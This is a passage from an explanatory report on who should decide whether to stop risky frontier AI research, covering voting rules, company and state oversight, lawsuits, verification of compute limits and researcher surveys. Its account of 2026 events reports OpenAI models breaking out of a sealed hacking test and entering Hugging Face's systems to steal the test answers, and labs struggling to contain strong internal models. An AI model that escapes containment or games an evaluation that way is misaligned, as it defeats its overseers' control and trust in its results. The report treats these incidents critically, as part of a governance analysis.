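| Three must agree | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Four must agree | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| All five must agree | almost 0% | 23% |

The best voting rule depends on how much more damage is done by allowing a harmful project than by blocking a good one. If good and harmful projects are equally common, requiring four of the five labs to agree is better than a simple majority once that ratio exceeds about 19. Requiring all five to agree is best only if the ratio exceeds about 6,900. Someone who thinks a project could cause human extinction might accept a ratio that high, but for most research a unanimity rule would be far too cautious.

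These figures assume that the labs make independent mistakes. If all five rely on the same safety test, and the test is wrong 5% of the time, they will all be right or all be wrong. The chance that a harmful project goes ahead is then 5% under every rule in the table. Sharing information in this way weakens the curse, but it also removes the advantage of voting. (Labs that pool different evidence can do better, because each is then less likely to be wrong.)

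Shared incentives are more dangerous. If the prospect of profit raises each lab's chance of wrongly approving the project to 30%, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 83%, and even a majority vote would approve it 16% of the time. Another assumption in the model is that a project is equally good or bad whoever does it, but AI companies often think otherwise. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes labs that race because each thinks its rivals are less careful, which increases the danger for everyone.

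Labs that cannot hold a vote can still correct for the unilateralist's curse. Before acting, a lab can ask what it should believe if every other lab has looked at the same project and declined. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, a single decision-maker should act on any positive estimate of a project's value, but each of four decision-makers should act only if its estimate is at least as large as a typical error.

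If the labs vote, someone has to decide who is included. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to carry out a project leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was wrong. A vote among frontier AI companies would have this bias, since it would exclude researchers who refused to build such models.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that people who defied the majority have often done great good. One of its examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who made his staff wash their hands when most of his profession saw no need. The essay argues that people already face strong pressure to conform and that a rule requiring conformity would add to it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that such a rule might not have improved history overall. But doctors who regretted washing their hands could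 have stopped, and the objection is much weaker when a mistake can't be undone.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks existing institutions often deal with the curse. A chemist with some doubts about a promising malaria drug can still send it on for further testing, which is designed to catch side effects. He expects the curse to matter most when there is a small chance of an enormous disaster, when regulation is weak, or when the technology is new, and says all three apply to future AI.

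### Companies and their funders

The company that runs a project has the best information about it and can stop it the same day, but its incentives are much worse. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments needs revenue from new models, and its investors have paid for fast progress. A public funder has less to gain from a risky project, but it can refuse only those who need its money.

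Some AI companies have tried to protect their decisions from investors. OpenAI gave control to the board of a non-profit, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had the legal power to do this, but Altman was reinstated within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return.

Companies also lack authority over the people they put at risk. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) discusses Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave. The paper grants that the company has thought carefully and published its reasoning, but argues that neither amounts to permission from the public. Likewise, a company does not gain the public's permission to train a dangerous model by explaining its decision well.

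A careful company's best defence is that its restraint may influence others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models an industry in which competing labs put 50% of their resources into research and the risk of disaster is 75%. If one lab cuts its research almost to zero, its rivals cut their share to 35% and the risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as a common rule would achieve. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate how one company's restraint can be worthwhile but far from sufficient.

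### The state

A state can require licences, inspect laboratories and punish companies that disobey, and an elected government has a better claim than a board of directors to decide which risks the public should take. The state's main weakness is its lack of knowledge. Officials depend on companies for much of their information and often for expert staff, so the companies can end up guiding their own regulators. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people, after American regulators let Boeing do much of the checking itself.

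Established companies can also use regulation against smaller rivals, so strict rules can benefit the companies they are meant to restrain. If a licence to train large models cost $20 million, a company that spends billions on computing could easily pay it, while a new competitor might give up. The danger is smaller if the rules apply only to the largest training runs, which small companies cannot afford anyway.

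Companies can resist rules by appealing to national rivalry. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), OpenAI has opposed some regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, by arguing that they would harm the United States in its race with China. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) A government that wants to win the race also has a reason to approve a risky project.

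States can also abuse the power to stop research. Polanyi mentions that the Soviet Union suppressed genetics for 25 years. A government could block research that embarrasses it while secretly continuing dangerous work for its army. Courts, a free press and published reasons for decisions make this harder, but military research is often exempt from all three. Even a government that behaves well cannot stop a project abroad. Bostrom and colleagues note that relying on national laws can turn the unilateralist's curse into a problem between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a project will permit it.

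### The affected public

Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, argue that the public should decide whether AGI should be built at all before discussing how to make it safe. They say that everybody should have a say in a technology that could transform everybody's life, but that a few people at a few companies are currently making the choice. They cite human cloning as proof that societies can decide against a technology.

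Some companies ask members of the public how their models should behave. Lazar and Pascal welcome this but distinguish "democratic inputs" from democratic control, because a company that invites opinions still chooses which questions to ask. They want strong public oversight and a publicly funded developer that works only in the public interest. They also fear that AGI could end democracy if it governed better than people do, because voters might gradually let it make the rules and then let it choose society's goals.

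Inventors in a free society don't normally need the public's permission, and nobody voted on the printing press or the internet. This is a good argument against requiring permission for most inventions. It is weaker for AGI, because some of its developers say it could kill everyone, and people who want nothing to do with it cannot opt out of that risk.

The public's greatest weakness is knowledge, which Philip Kitcher's ideal of well-ordered science is meant to remedy. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Science’s Social Responsibility*, a 2002 review of Kitcher's book, the philosopher Dale Jamieson summarises how the ideal deliberation would set a research agenda:

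1. People with different preferences learn about the science and about one another's needs, and revise what they want.
2. They try to agree on which problems matter and how much.
3. Impartial experts estimate how likely different projects are to solve those problems.
4. A disinterested arbitrator uses these estimates to draw up possible research agendas.
5. The deliberators vote on which agenda best reflects the community's wishes.

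Kitcher wants to avoid both "vulgar democracy", in which research follows whatever people happen to want, and "elitism", in which scientists or the people who fund them choose. He calls science well ordered if its actual agenda matches the one that an ideal deliberation would have produced, though he does not expect any society to hold that deliberation.

Critics object that Kitcher's ideal, the research agenda that ideal deliberators would choose, gives real decision-makers nothing to follow. Kitcher replies that this confuses an ideal with the means of reaching it, since a doctor can aim at a patient's health without knowing how to cure every disease. Larroulet Philippi, in *Well-Ordered Science*, argues that the problem remains. A doctor can recognise a healthy patient, but nobody can know what the ideal deliberators would have chosen or how close the actual agenda comes to it. *Kitcher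 on Well-Ordered Science* (2013) argues that the usual arguments for democracy don't support the ideal. One reason to agree is that people gain no power from a vote that is only imagined.

The ideal of informed deliberation can still expose obvious failures. If a company never told the people at risk about a project, its decision clearly did not meet that ideal. But the ideal is much less useful for settling a close case, such as whether to train a model that would probably speed up both medicine and cyberattacks.

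Jamieson argues that if a fair process makes a decision acceptable, Kitcher has to accept the result even if the deliberators abandon cosmology or slightly harm the worst-off. If some results are unacceptable whatever the process, Kitcher needs a separate argument for ruling them out. Jamieson suspects that Kitcher assumes a fair process would produce the results he already favours. He also finds too little in Kitcher's book about privately funded research, where most decisions about frontier AI are made.

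*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that people can deliberate about trade-offs only if they know roughly what those trade-offs are, and that AGI developers themselves can't specify what they are building. This makes it hard for the public to approve a long programme of research in one vote. It matters less for a narrower question, such as whether to allow a particular training run before certain safety tests exist. The residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, handled a similarly narrow question about recombinant DNA.

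Members of the public have less money at stake than companies do, but a majority may accept a risk that falls mainly on a minority. People affected by a project may also live in countries where they have no vote on it. The public can enforce its decision only through a government, so it shares many of the state's weaknesses.

### An international body

Only an international body could represent everyone at risk and stop a project from moving to a more permissive country. It could hire experts from many nations, which would make it harder for any one company or government to control. But member countries would have to give it access to their laboratories and accept its decisions, and a country that expects to win the AI race has little reason to do either.

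The closest model for international oversight of AI research is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not secretly making nuclear weapons. The number of countries with such weapons has grown from five to nine since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, far fewer than the 20 to 30 some people had predicted. But North Korea left the treaty in 2003, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council can use their vetoes to protect themselves and their allies from punishment. A change to a training method is also easier to hide than uranium, though inspectors could more easily find the large data centres that the biggest training runs need.

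If every country had to approve a decision, each would have a veto, and the table above suggests how often that could block something useful. A smaller group could move faster. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a joint project between companies and governments, led by the United States with its allies. According to the paper, such a project would have fewer legitimacy problems than a private company if several democratic governments formed it. This is plausible for the citizens of those countries, but people elsewhere would share the risk without a vote, and China might respond by speeding up its own research.

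Countries can achieve some things without a common authority. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that if one country found a way to keep advanced AI under control and shared the method, other countries would probably adopt it.

### A veto inside institutions

Some people would rather give existing institutions a veto than wait for a treaty. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes that universities and other research institutions set up committees that can stop the transfer or use of research in cases such as autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. It argues that ethics statements fail because the people who write them have no authority to stop anything.

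Their example is a university committee of three researchers, two specialists in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. Five of the eight must vote for a veto, so a tie lets the transfer go ahead. The committee has 30 days to decide, gives its reasons in public, and may act only on risks defined in advance. Researchers can appeal to a separate board, and the committee reconsiders every veto each year. Funders could make such a committee a condition of their grants.

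Sahoo and colleagues support the idea of a veto with a simple model of how responsibility shrinks along a chain of people. With *n* people in the chain, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is 0.95^(*n* − 1) / *n*, which for six people is about 13%. They assume that a veto raises this share to 100%, so the model describes what would happen if a veto worked perfectly but gives no evidence that it would.

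Sahoo and colleagues answer three objections. One is that governments or other hostile groups could take over a committee and suppress research they dislike. The researchers admit the danger and rely on narrow rules, mixed membership and appeals to limit it. These safeguards would help at an independent university but would do little in a country where the government appoints both the committee and the appeals board.

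Another objection is that vetoes would slow research. The plan's proponents expect a delay of 30 to 60 days and say that scientists could still investigate and publish freely, since the veto covers only what happens after publication. Yet their sample grant condition requires review before publication, and one of their case studies treats publication as a point where a veto could have applied. A university would have to decide whether the veto covers publication before adopting the plan, because delaying a licence is a much smaller restriction than blocking a paper.

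The remaining objection is that nobody elected the committee. Sahoo and colleagues reply that it should hold public meetings and that the communities most at risk should lead it. In their example, however, community representatives have only two of the eight votes, so they could not impose or prevent a veto on their own. Giving them a majority would strengthen the committee's claim to speak for those at risk, but the committee would then need more help with technical questions.

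The plan also fits frontier AI poorly, because a committee that controls only transfer and use could not stop a company from training a dangerous model and keeping it for itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor who could stop such training. The supervisor would work inside the company with an employee's access and could halt any action on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a set size or letting AI agents operate outside a sealed test system. All participating companies would pay into a common fund for supervisors' salaries, so that no company paid its own supervisor.

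This would combine a company insider's knowledge with an outsider's incentives. Companies could still weaken it by keeping important work off the list or by ending the contract, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues think the arrangement would eventually need legal backing. The supervisor would also have to be willing to use its power. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many smaller measures against the bank, but it never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

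## Who decides about frontier AI research in practice

As of December 2026, no American law requires a company to get permission before it trains a frontier model. The leaders of a few companies choose which models to train, how to train them and whether to use them for further research. Governments gained some power over releases during the year but hardly any over research, so a company can usually still use a model it withholds from the public to build the next one.

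### The companies

A company can stop its own research quickly if it wants to. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test of hacking skill and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the stronger model, an unreleased research prototype, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training.

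The same freedom lets a company carry on when its staff are worried. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that by November, many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would not slow research if the company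 used those models to develop stronger ones. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### What the "Pacing the Frontier" signers asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of several AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and they ask the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

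They do not ask anyone to slow down now. They also do not say what should trigger a slowdown, how long it should last or who should order it.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list from the first day, with 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. A comparison with staff numbers on LinkedIn, which thezvi quotes, suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are weak evidence of what the other employees think. But the signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so some of the people with the most control over frontier research were asking for help restraining it.

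The signers disagreed about how much restraint they wanted. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects some of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI as saying that most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's.

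Nate Soares, who runs the AI safety organisation MIRI, thought the wording far too mild. He says that some experts give AI a 2% to 20% chance of destroying civilisation and others more than 90%, and that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, officials would close it immediately. His comparison is a good argument against treating the low estimates as reassuring, but officials can close a bridge only because they have authority over it. The signers were asking for somebody to create such an authority for AI.

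### How Anthropic's position changed

On 4 June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped on the same terms. It rejected stopping alone because this would only change which company led the field, according to Quartz (2026).

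That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked for binding rules on releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aircraft. Outside testers would check each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed. Under this proposal, a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

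In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) made three proposals about research itself. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access, companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have been pointless because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

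Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to the first step, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The evaluators' job is to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a more powerful supervisor, who could halt a training run.

At the end of November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

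Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers 14 days absurdly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI starts improving itself rapidly. The waits would then add up to

6 × 14 = 84 days.

A legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would give a delay of 360 to 540 days, close to the lower end of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. The actual delay would be shorter, because a company can continue its research with the previous model while it waits, losing only the extra speed that the new model would have provided.

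### Critics of the companies' proposals

Some critics suspect that companies want rules that would protect them from competition. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed the statement, replies that everyone he knows among the signers is sincere. He may well be right, but a rule can protect established companies even if its supporters are sincere.

Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology companies, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he still doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A Chinese critique, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before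 its June statement. The timing shows that the company had money at stake, but not why it made the statement.

Companies' lobbying is better evidence of what they want than what they say publicly. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, is OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. A company that supports pacing in principle should support some kind of audit, since nobody can enforce a common limit without checking whether companies comply.

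Another objection is that a leading lab can use its best model to extend its lead. Willison (2026) quotes a proposal by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard that the lab with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier research, but everyone else should be able to. Howard says the frontier would then stop advancing, but a rival could use the model to build a better one. The rule would still make it harder for one company to pull far ahead.

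Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposes a coordinated slowdown even though Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement, which shows that a senior scientist's signature does little to commit a company. His opposition matters because Meta could undermine an agreement among the others, as the unilateralist's curse implies.

The US government's main objection to a pause has been China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not, according to Axios. This is a reasonable argument against a long pause by the United States alone. It is weaker against a short one, because a country six months ahead could stop for three months and still lead. The signers want several countries to slow down together, and the argument works against that only if China would refuse to join or would cheat undetected.

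### What governments can reach

Governments now have several measures aimed at frontier AI, but few of them apply to research inside a company.

| Measure | What it covers | Binding? | Can officials use it to stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Government access to models before release | No | No |
| US export controls | Who may receive a model | Yes | Not directly |
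| White House Accord, September 2026 | Companies' own controls and audits | No | No |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Mainly disclosure | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Mainly models on the European market | Yes | Generally not |
| Manchester Compact | Human control, disclosure and independent checks | Only proposed | Undecided |
| US–China talks | Dialogue and warnings about incidents | No | No |

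The June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. It expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. The administration has refused to publish information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what would cause officials to block a model.

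Export controls could disrupt some research, because American rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export. But officials designed these controls to keep technology away from other countries. The controls are a poor tool for deciding whether an experiment is safe, since an all-American team could run the same experiment without violating them.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document lists four layers of checks for companies to adopt, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Checks like these could cover research as well as products. But President Trump called the accord only "morally binding", and Basu describes it as industry self-regulation.

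State laws are binding but mostly require companies to disclose information. Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from lawmakers behind the three laws, calls the summer's hacking incidents a "warning shot". California's law comes closest to covering research, because companies must file summaries of internal risk. If a summary alarmed state officials, they would need some other legal power to stop the work.

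When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware got it to agree that a safety committee of its non-profit could require the company to halt a release. They were able to get this commitment because they oversee charities, so they could not easily do the same with a company that has no non-profit in charge.

The European Union's AI Act largely exempts research. Article 2 excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. A company that never sells a model can therefore use it for its own research with few obligations under the Act. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, goes further. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing a high-risk model only if they themselves judge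 the risks acceptable.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI similarly apply to services for the public in China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public. Lawmakers have practical reasons to regulate products, because officials can inspect them and users can complain about them. They also wanted to avoid burdening universities. But these exemptions cover a company's most powerful internal model as well as a student's experiment.

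A British proposal could reach further. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Self-improvement happens during research, so a compact that covered only products would not address the danger Burnham described.

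In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this. None of this limits research yet, but it suggests that China is less certain to refuse to cooperate than Bessent claimed in September.

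### The courts

American courts have received two lawsuits with opposing aims. In one, filed on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

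The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since executives can hold the same opinion without conspiring. But a pact to delay better models would be legally risky, even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. American law does generally let competitors lobby the government together, so a joint request for public rules is much safer than a private agreement.

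Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman says safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results, but it might not be enough for an agreement to delay training, because customers could say the delay had denied them a better product.

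In the other lawsuit, filed in San Francisco on 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits ask the court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the non-profits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity.

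The plaintiffs face a difficult case. The law they rely on requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and most of the harm they fear has not happened. A judge would also have to define the forbidden research precisely enough for a company to know when it was breaking the order. The suit could also discourage executives from giving honest warnings if they conclude that those warnings will be used against them in court.

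### Whether anyone could enforce a limit on research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit large training runs and ban some kinds of AI research. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. In a later study, from 2026, Aaron Scher of MIRI examined 28 ways to verify limits on research.

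Large training runs are the easier part. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a company uses eight of them at 40% of full speed, they do 3.2 × 10¹⁵. To reach the 10²⁶ operations in California's definition of a frontier model, they would need

10²⁶ ÷ (3.2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about a thousand years. A company that wants to finish in a few months needs many thousands of chips, along with buildings and a power supply that are hard to hide.

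Research on better training methods is much harder to detect. Scher's study found that about half of the innovations it examined needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. His colleague Peter Barnett had reached a similar conclusion in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which examined 36 improvements to pretraining. A university department or a small company can afford eight chips, so an inspector who looked only for large data centres would miss research done there.

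Limits can still be useful. The other half of the innovations needed more computing power, and a company still needs a large run to turn a clever method into a frontier model. If inspectors could stop the large runs, they would delay the most dangerous result. Limits based on pretraining loss would require even closer access, because inspectors can't measure a model's loss from outside the building.

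A ban on particular kinds of research would also have to define which experiments it covers. Scher remarks that the downstream effects of research are hard to predict. An inspector who read Google's transformer paper in 2017 would have seen a better way to translate sentences. A rule broad enough to cover that paper would also have covered much harmless work, and a narrower rule would probably have missed the paper. Inspectors can more reliably enforce a limit on something they can count, such as chips or computing operations, even if that limit matches the danger less exactly.

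### When AI systems do the research

AI systems already do much of the work in frontier research. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own systems, according to Quartz, and engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. In a survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that AI had increased their output about fourfold. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern".

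When AI speeds up coding, model development as a whole speeds up by less, because it also includes work such as choosing experiments and waiting for results. Suppose coding takes 40% of development time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The total time falls from 100 to 60 + 5 = 65, so development is only about 1.5 times as fast.

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Things may have changed quickly, or the two statements may have been based on different measures. A regulator who relied on public statements would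 have trouble knowing when automated research had become dangerous.

Automation also weakens some of the checks inside a company. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought both it and OpenAI were acting irresponsibly. When people do most of the research, a company that loses enough of them has to slow down. If AI agents can take over their work, resignations will matter less. With a smaller research staff, fewer people could notice something wrong and tell outsiders.

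Reviewers may also struggle to keep up. A team that can carefully check 100 changes a day could review 10% of the work at a lab that makes 1,000, but only 1.25% if the lab's output grew eightfold. The company can have other AI models do the checking, but then people have to decide how far to trust those models. However, a company can record everything its agents do, so an inspector with access to complete records might learn more about automated research than about work that people discuss in meetings. The company would have to grant that access, or a new law would have to require it.

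As agents choose more of the experiments, human control shifts to the people who set the agents' goals and decide how much computing power they get. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a control of this kind because it restricts what a new model may work on, but it covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The new model could still work on safety methods during the wait, and RLHF also began as a safety method. To enforce the wait strictly, Anthropic would have to judge which of the model's safety projects would also make the next model more capable.

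## What researchers and the public say about who should decide

Most AI researchers don't work for the few companies that train frontier models, so they have little say in what those companies do, and the public has even less. Surveys of both groups matter for legitimacy because they can show which decisions and decision-makers people would accept. But a majority can be wrong about whether harms are foreseeable, so surveys can't settle that question.

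### How researchers weigh benefits against harms

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published in leading AI venues. Asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, about 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 38% gave it at least 10%.

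O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers in June and July 2024. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 54% of respondents said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are roughly equal, and 9% said the risks are greater. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 3% named existential risk, 11% malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation.

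O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. But the two surveys are compatible, because many researchers take extinction seriously without naming it as their main worry. Somebody who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction can still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The answers behind the 3% also fell into about 50 categories, so every worry got a small share.

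Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving different questions to random groups. In one group, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. In another, 51% gave at least a 10% chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second outcome is just one way the first could happen, so its probability should be no higher, but the difference between the groups is small enough to be chance.

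Wording affected researchers' date estimates much more. Some researchers estimated the chance that machines would surpass people at every task by certain years, while others named the year by which the chance would reach 50%. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. A policy based on researchers' timelines could therefore change greatly depending on the question's wording.

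Both surveys could also miss people who don't answer such emails. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors, and about 4% of them ended up in the results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation to the Grace survey. She suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Even if they were, Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes.

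### How fast researchers want AI to develop

Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make researchers "most optimistic for humanity's future". They told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so nobody had to worry about a rival getting ahead. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the answers of the 675 people who received this question:

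| Preferred rate | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

In 2023, researchers were almost evenly divided, with about 38% wanting faster progress and 35% wanting slower progress. In the 2024 survey, 29% agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and about 40% disagreed. The difference may not reflect a move towards caution, because someone who wants somewhat faster progress could easily disagree with "as quickly as possible".

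Opinion seems to have changed by late 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Part of the increase in support may come from the survey's asking about the frontier rather than all AI progress, since a researcher could want faster work on medical AI and slower work on the largest models. But the researchers also had new reasons for concern, including the summer's hacking incidents and the statement on pacing by employees of the leading companies.

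Researchers who agree about a danger can still disagree about who should deal with it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it, and some thought certain remedies could be worse than the problem. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive progress than those at frontier companies.

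### Whom researchers hold responsible

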